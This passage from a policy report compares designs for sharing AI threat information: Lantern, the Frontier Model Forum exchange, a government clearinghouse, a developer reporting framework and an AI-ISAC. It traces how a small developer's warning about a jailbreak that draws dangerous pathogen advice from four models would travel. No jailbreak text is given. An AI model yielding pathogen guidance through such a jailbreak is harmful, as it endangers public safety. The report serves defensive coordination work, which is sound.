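Companies report these outcomes voluntarily, so the true numbers may be higher. The number of companies reporting outcomes rose from nine in 2024 to 21 in 2025, but the number of accounts they acted against fell by 69%. Offenders may have changed their behaviour, the signals may have become less useful, or a few large cases may have inflated the 2024 figure. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they let outsiders ask about the fall. The FMF publishes no comparable figures.

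A Lantern participant can contribute by sharing signals, commenting on the quality of other companies' signals, or reporting what it did with them. An AI exchange could adopt this broad definition of a contribution. A small developer may rarely discover an attack, but it can test a jailbreak on its own model and report the result.

To join Lantern, companies must meet legal, ethical and security requirements and sign an agreement with the other participants. Participants undergo a compliance review every year. They may share only signals that relate to breaches of their rules against child sexual exploitation, and each signal needs at least one standard label. A company can remove its own signals but not those of others. Participants removed 44,210 signals in 2025, some because of limits on how long Lantern keeps data.

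Participants in the programme largely agree on what they are looking for, because child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere. But AI developers set different limits on requests about pathogens or hacking, so one may accept a request that another refuses. They would therefore need to share the reason for a warning as well as the prompt.

### Designs for an AI clearinghouse or sharing centre

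In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a scheme that would give the US government a clearinghouse for "dual-use capabilities". These are abilities of AI models that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as making biological weapons much easier to produce. Some also have defensive uses. The three-step scheme adapts a practice from software security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

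1. A finder, such as an AI developer or an independent researcher, sends evidence of the capability to a government coordinator.
2. The coordinator decides which reports are important and sends them to "defenders", including specialist agencies and AI developers.
3. The defenders assess the danger and prepare countermeasures before the finding becomes public.

Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, while independent researchers could report voluntarily. Each type of risk would have a lead agency, so that a biological finding would not wait while officials argued over who was responsible. The paper warns that a vague definition of dual-use capabilities could lead some companies to report too much for fear of liability and others to report too little because they were unsure that legal protections covered them.

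Kolt and colleagues' framework from the same year relies more on exchange between developers. Governments, developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, the same remedy for withholding as in the earlier example of six firms. The independent experts would help governments decide what to ask for, and would need strong information security.

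*AI Integrity* (2026), by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, argues that the US government's planned sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, would serve critical industries that use AI but leave out the companies that build it. They propose an AI-ISAC with five frontier developers as members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Four cloud companies and four US security agencies would also take part. Companies would report attacks, and the agencies would tell them which foreign groups were targeting AI developers and how.

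| | Government clearinghouse | Reporting framework | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Developers, researchers and other finders | Developers of frontier models | The named companies and agencies |
| Who receives | Agencies and companies that the coordinator selects | Governments, contributing developers and independent experts | The same members |
| What is compulsory | Some reports by developers | Nothing in itself, though it could support legal duties | Nothing, as is usual for an ISAC |
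| Who pays | Mainly the government | Developers prepare reports, governments build expert teams | Unsettled, though DHS would set it up |
| Protection for contributors | Clearer legal rules for reporting | Safe harbours and limits on who sees what | An antitrust safe harbour for sharing attacks on AI models |

The AI-ISAC's protection from antitrust law is the hardest to deliver, because DHS cannot grant it without Congress. The clearinghouse depends on Congress even more, for its coordinator, budget and reporting duties. Developers could start the reporting framework without new legislation, but they would lack any safe harbour that requires it.

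The designs also differ in cost. AIS, an automated service, cost $12 million a year before anyone had shown that it worked. An AI exchange would handle far fewer records, but would need specialists who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Its main expense would probably be staff, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible improvements in AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and does not support any one of the three designs over the others. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing company involved in several of the 2026 incidents. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations,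 such as those on security testing and audits, but does not list information sharing among them.

### A small developer's warning

Suppose a company with 15 employees builds an AI assistant for biology laboratories. Its staff discover a jailbreak that gets detailed advice about a dangerous pathogen from four models. Two belong to FMF members and one to a frontier developer outside the FMF. Anyone can download the fourth. The table shows what could happen to a warning about it today, in an AI exchange with Lantern's rules, and under the three proposals.

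| Channel | Whom the company tells | Who hears next | Where the warning may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF exchange today | Each affected developer separately | Other FMF members, if one of the two passes it on | At the edge of the FMF |
| Exchange with Lantern's rules | All participants, once it has been admitted | Each participant's investigators | At developers that have not joined |
| Government clearinghouse | The coordinator | The lead agency for biological risks and selected developers | At the coordinator, if it misjudges the report |
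| Reporting framework | The other participants, if it qualifies as a frontier developer | Governments, contributing developers and experts | At developers that do not contribute |
| AI-ISAC | A member company or agency | The other members | At developers that are not on the list |

Of the three proposals, only the clearinghouse is designed to accept reports from a company like this one. The reporting framework might exclude the company because its own model is not at the frontier. The AI-ISAC explicitly excludes it, although a member could forward its warning. Even if one did, the company might never learn whether anyone had fixed the problem, and it might not receive the next warning about a jailbreak that works on its own assistant.

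A rule that only contributors receive information would also exclude some developers that need it. The company would qualify because it reported this jailbreak, but another small developer with the same weakness and nothing to report would not. Lantern's broader definition of a contribution would help, because the second developer could qualify by testing the jailbreak and reporting the result.

Sending the warning to one central office also has a drawback. Suppose a small company emails all four affected developers, including the one that released the downloadable model, and each has an independent 70% chance of acting correctly on the unexpected email. The chance that all four do so is 24% (0.7⁴). Now suppose the company contacts only a clearinghouse, which has a 90% chance of handling the report correctly, and each developer then has a 90% chance of acting on the official warning.

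| Result | Four separate emails | One clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| All four developers act | 0.7⁴ = 24% | 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 59% |
| No developer acts | 0.3⁴ = 1% | About 10% |

With these invented figures, the clearinghouse more than doubles the chance of a complete response but makes total failure about twelve times as likely. The company should therefore use the clearinghouse and also contact the developers directly, releasing the details in stages as described earlier.

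The clearinghouse would be useful even if every developer responded to emailed reports. A small company may not know whether the biological advice it obtained through a jailbreak would work, and it should not test the advice in a laboratory. A government biologist or the independent experts in Kolt and colleagues' framework could assess it. If the advice is wrong, the developers can fix the jailbreak without treating it as an emergency.

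The best design would let anyone report a threat through a secure form and get a prompt acknowledgement, while allowing only vetted staff to see working jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could add such a form to its existing exchange without admitting new members. It would also need permission to pass warnings to developers outside the exchange.

The downloadable model would remain a problem under every design. Its developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies that people already have. An advantage of including cloud companies in an AI-ISAC is that they could warn customers who run the model on their servers. For copies on private computers, the government would have to rely on defences outside the model, such as asking companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for the pathogen more carefully.
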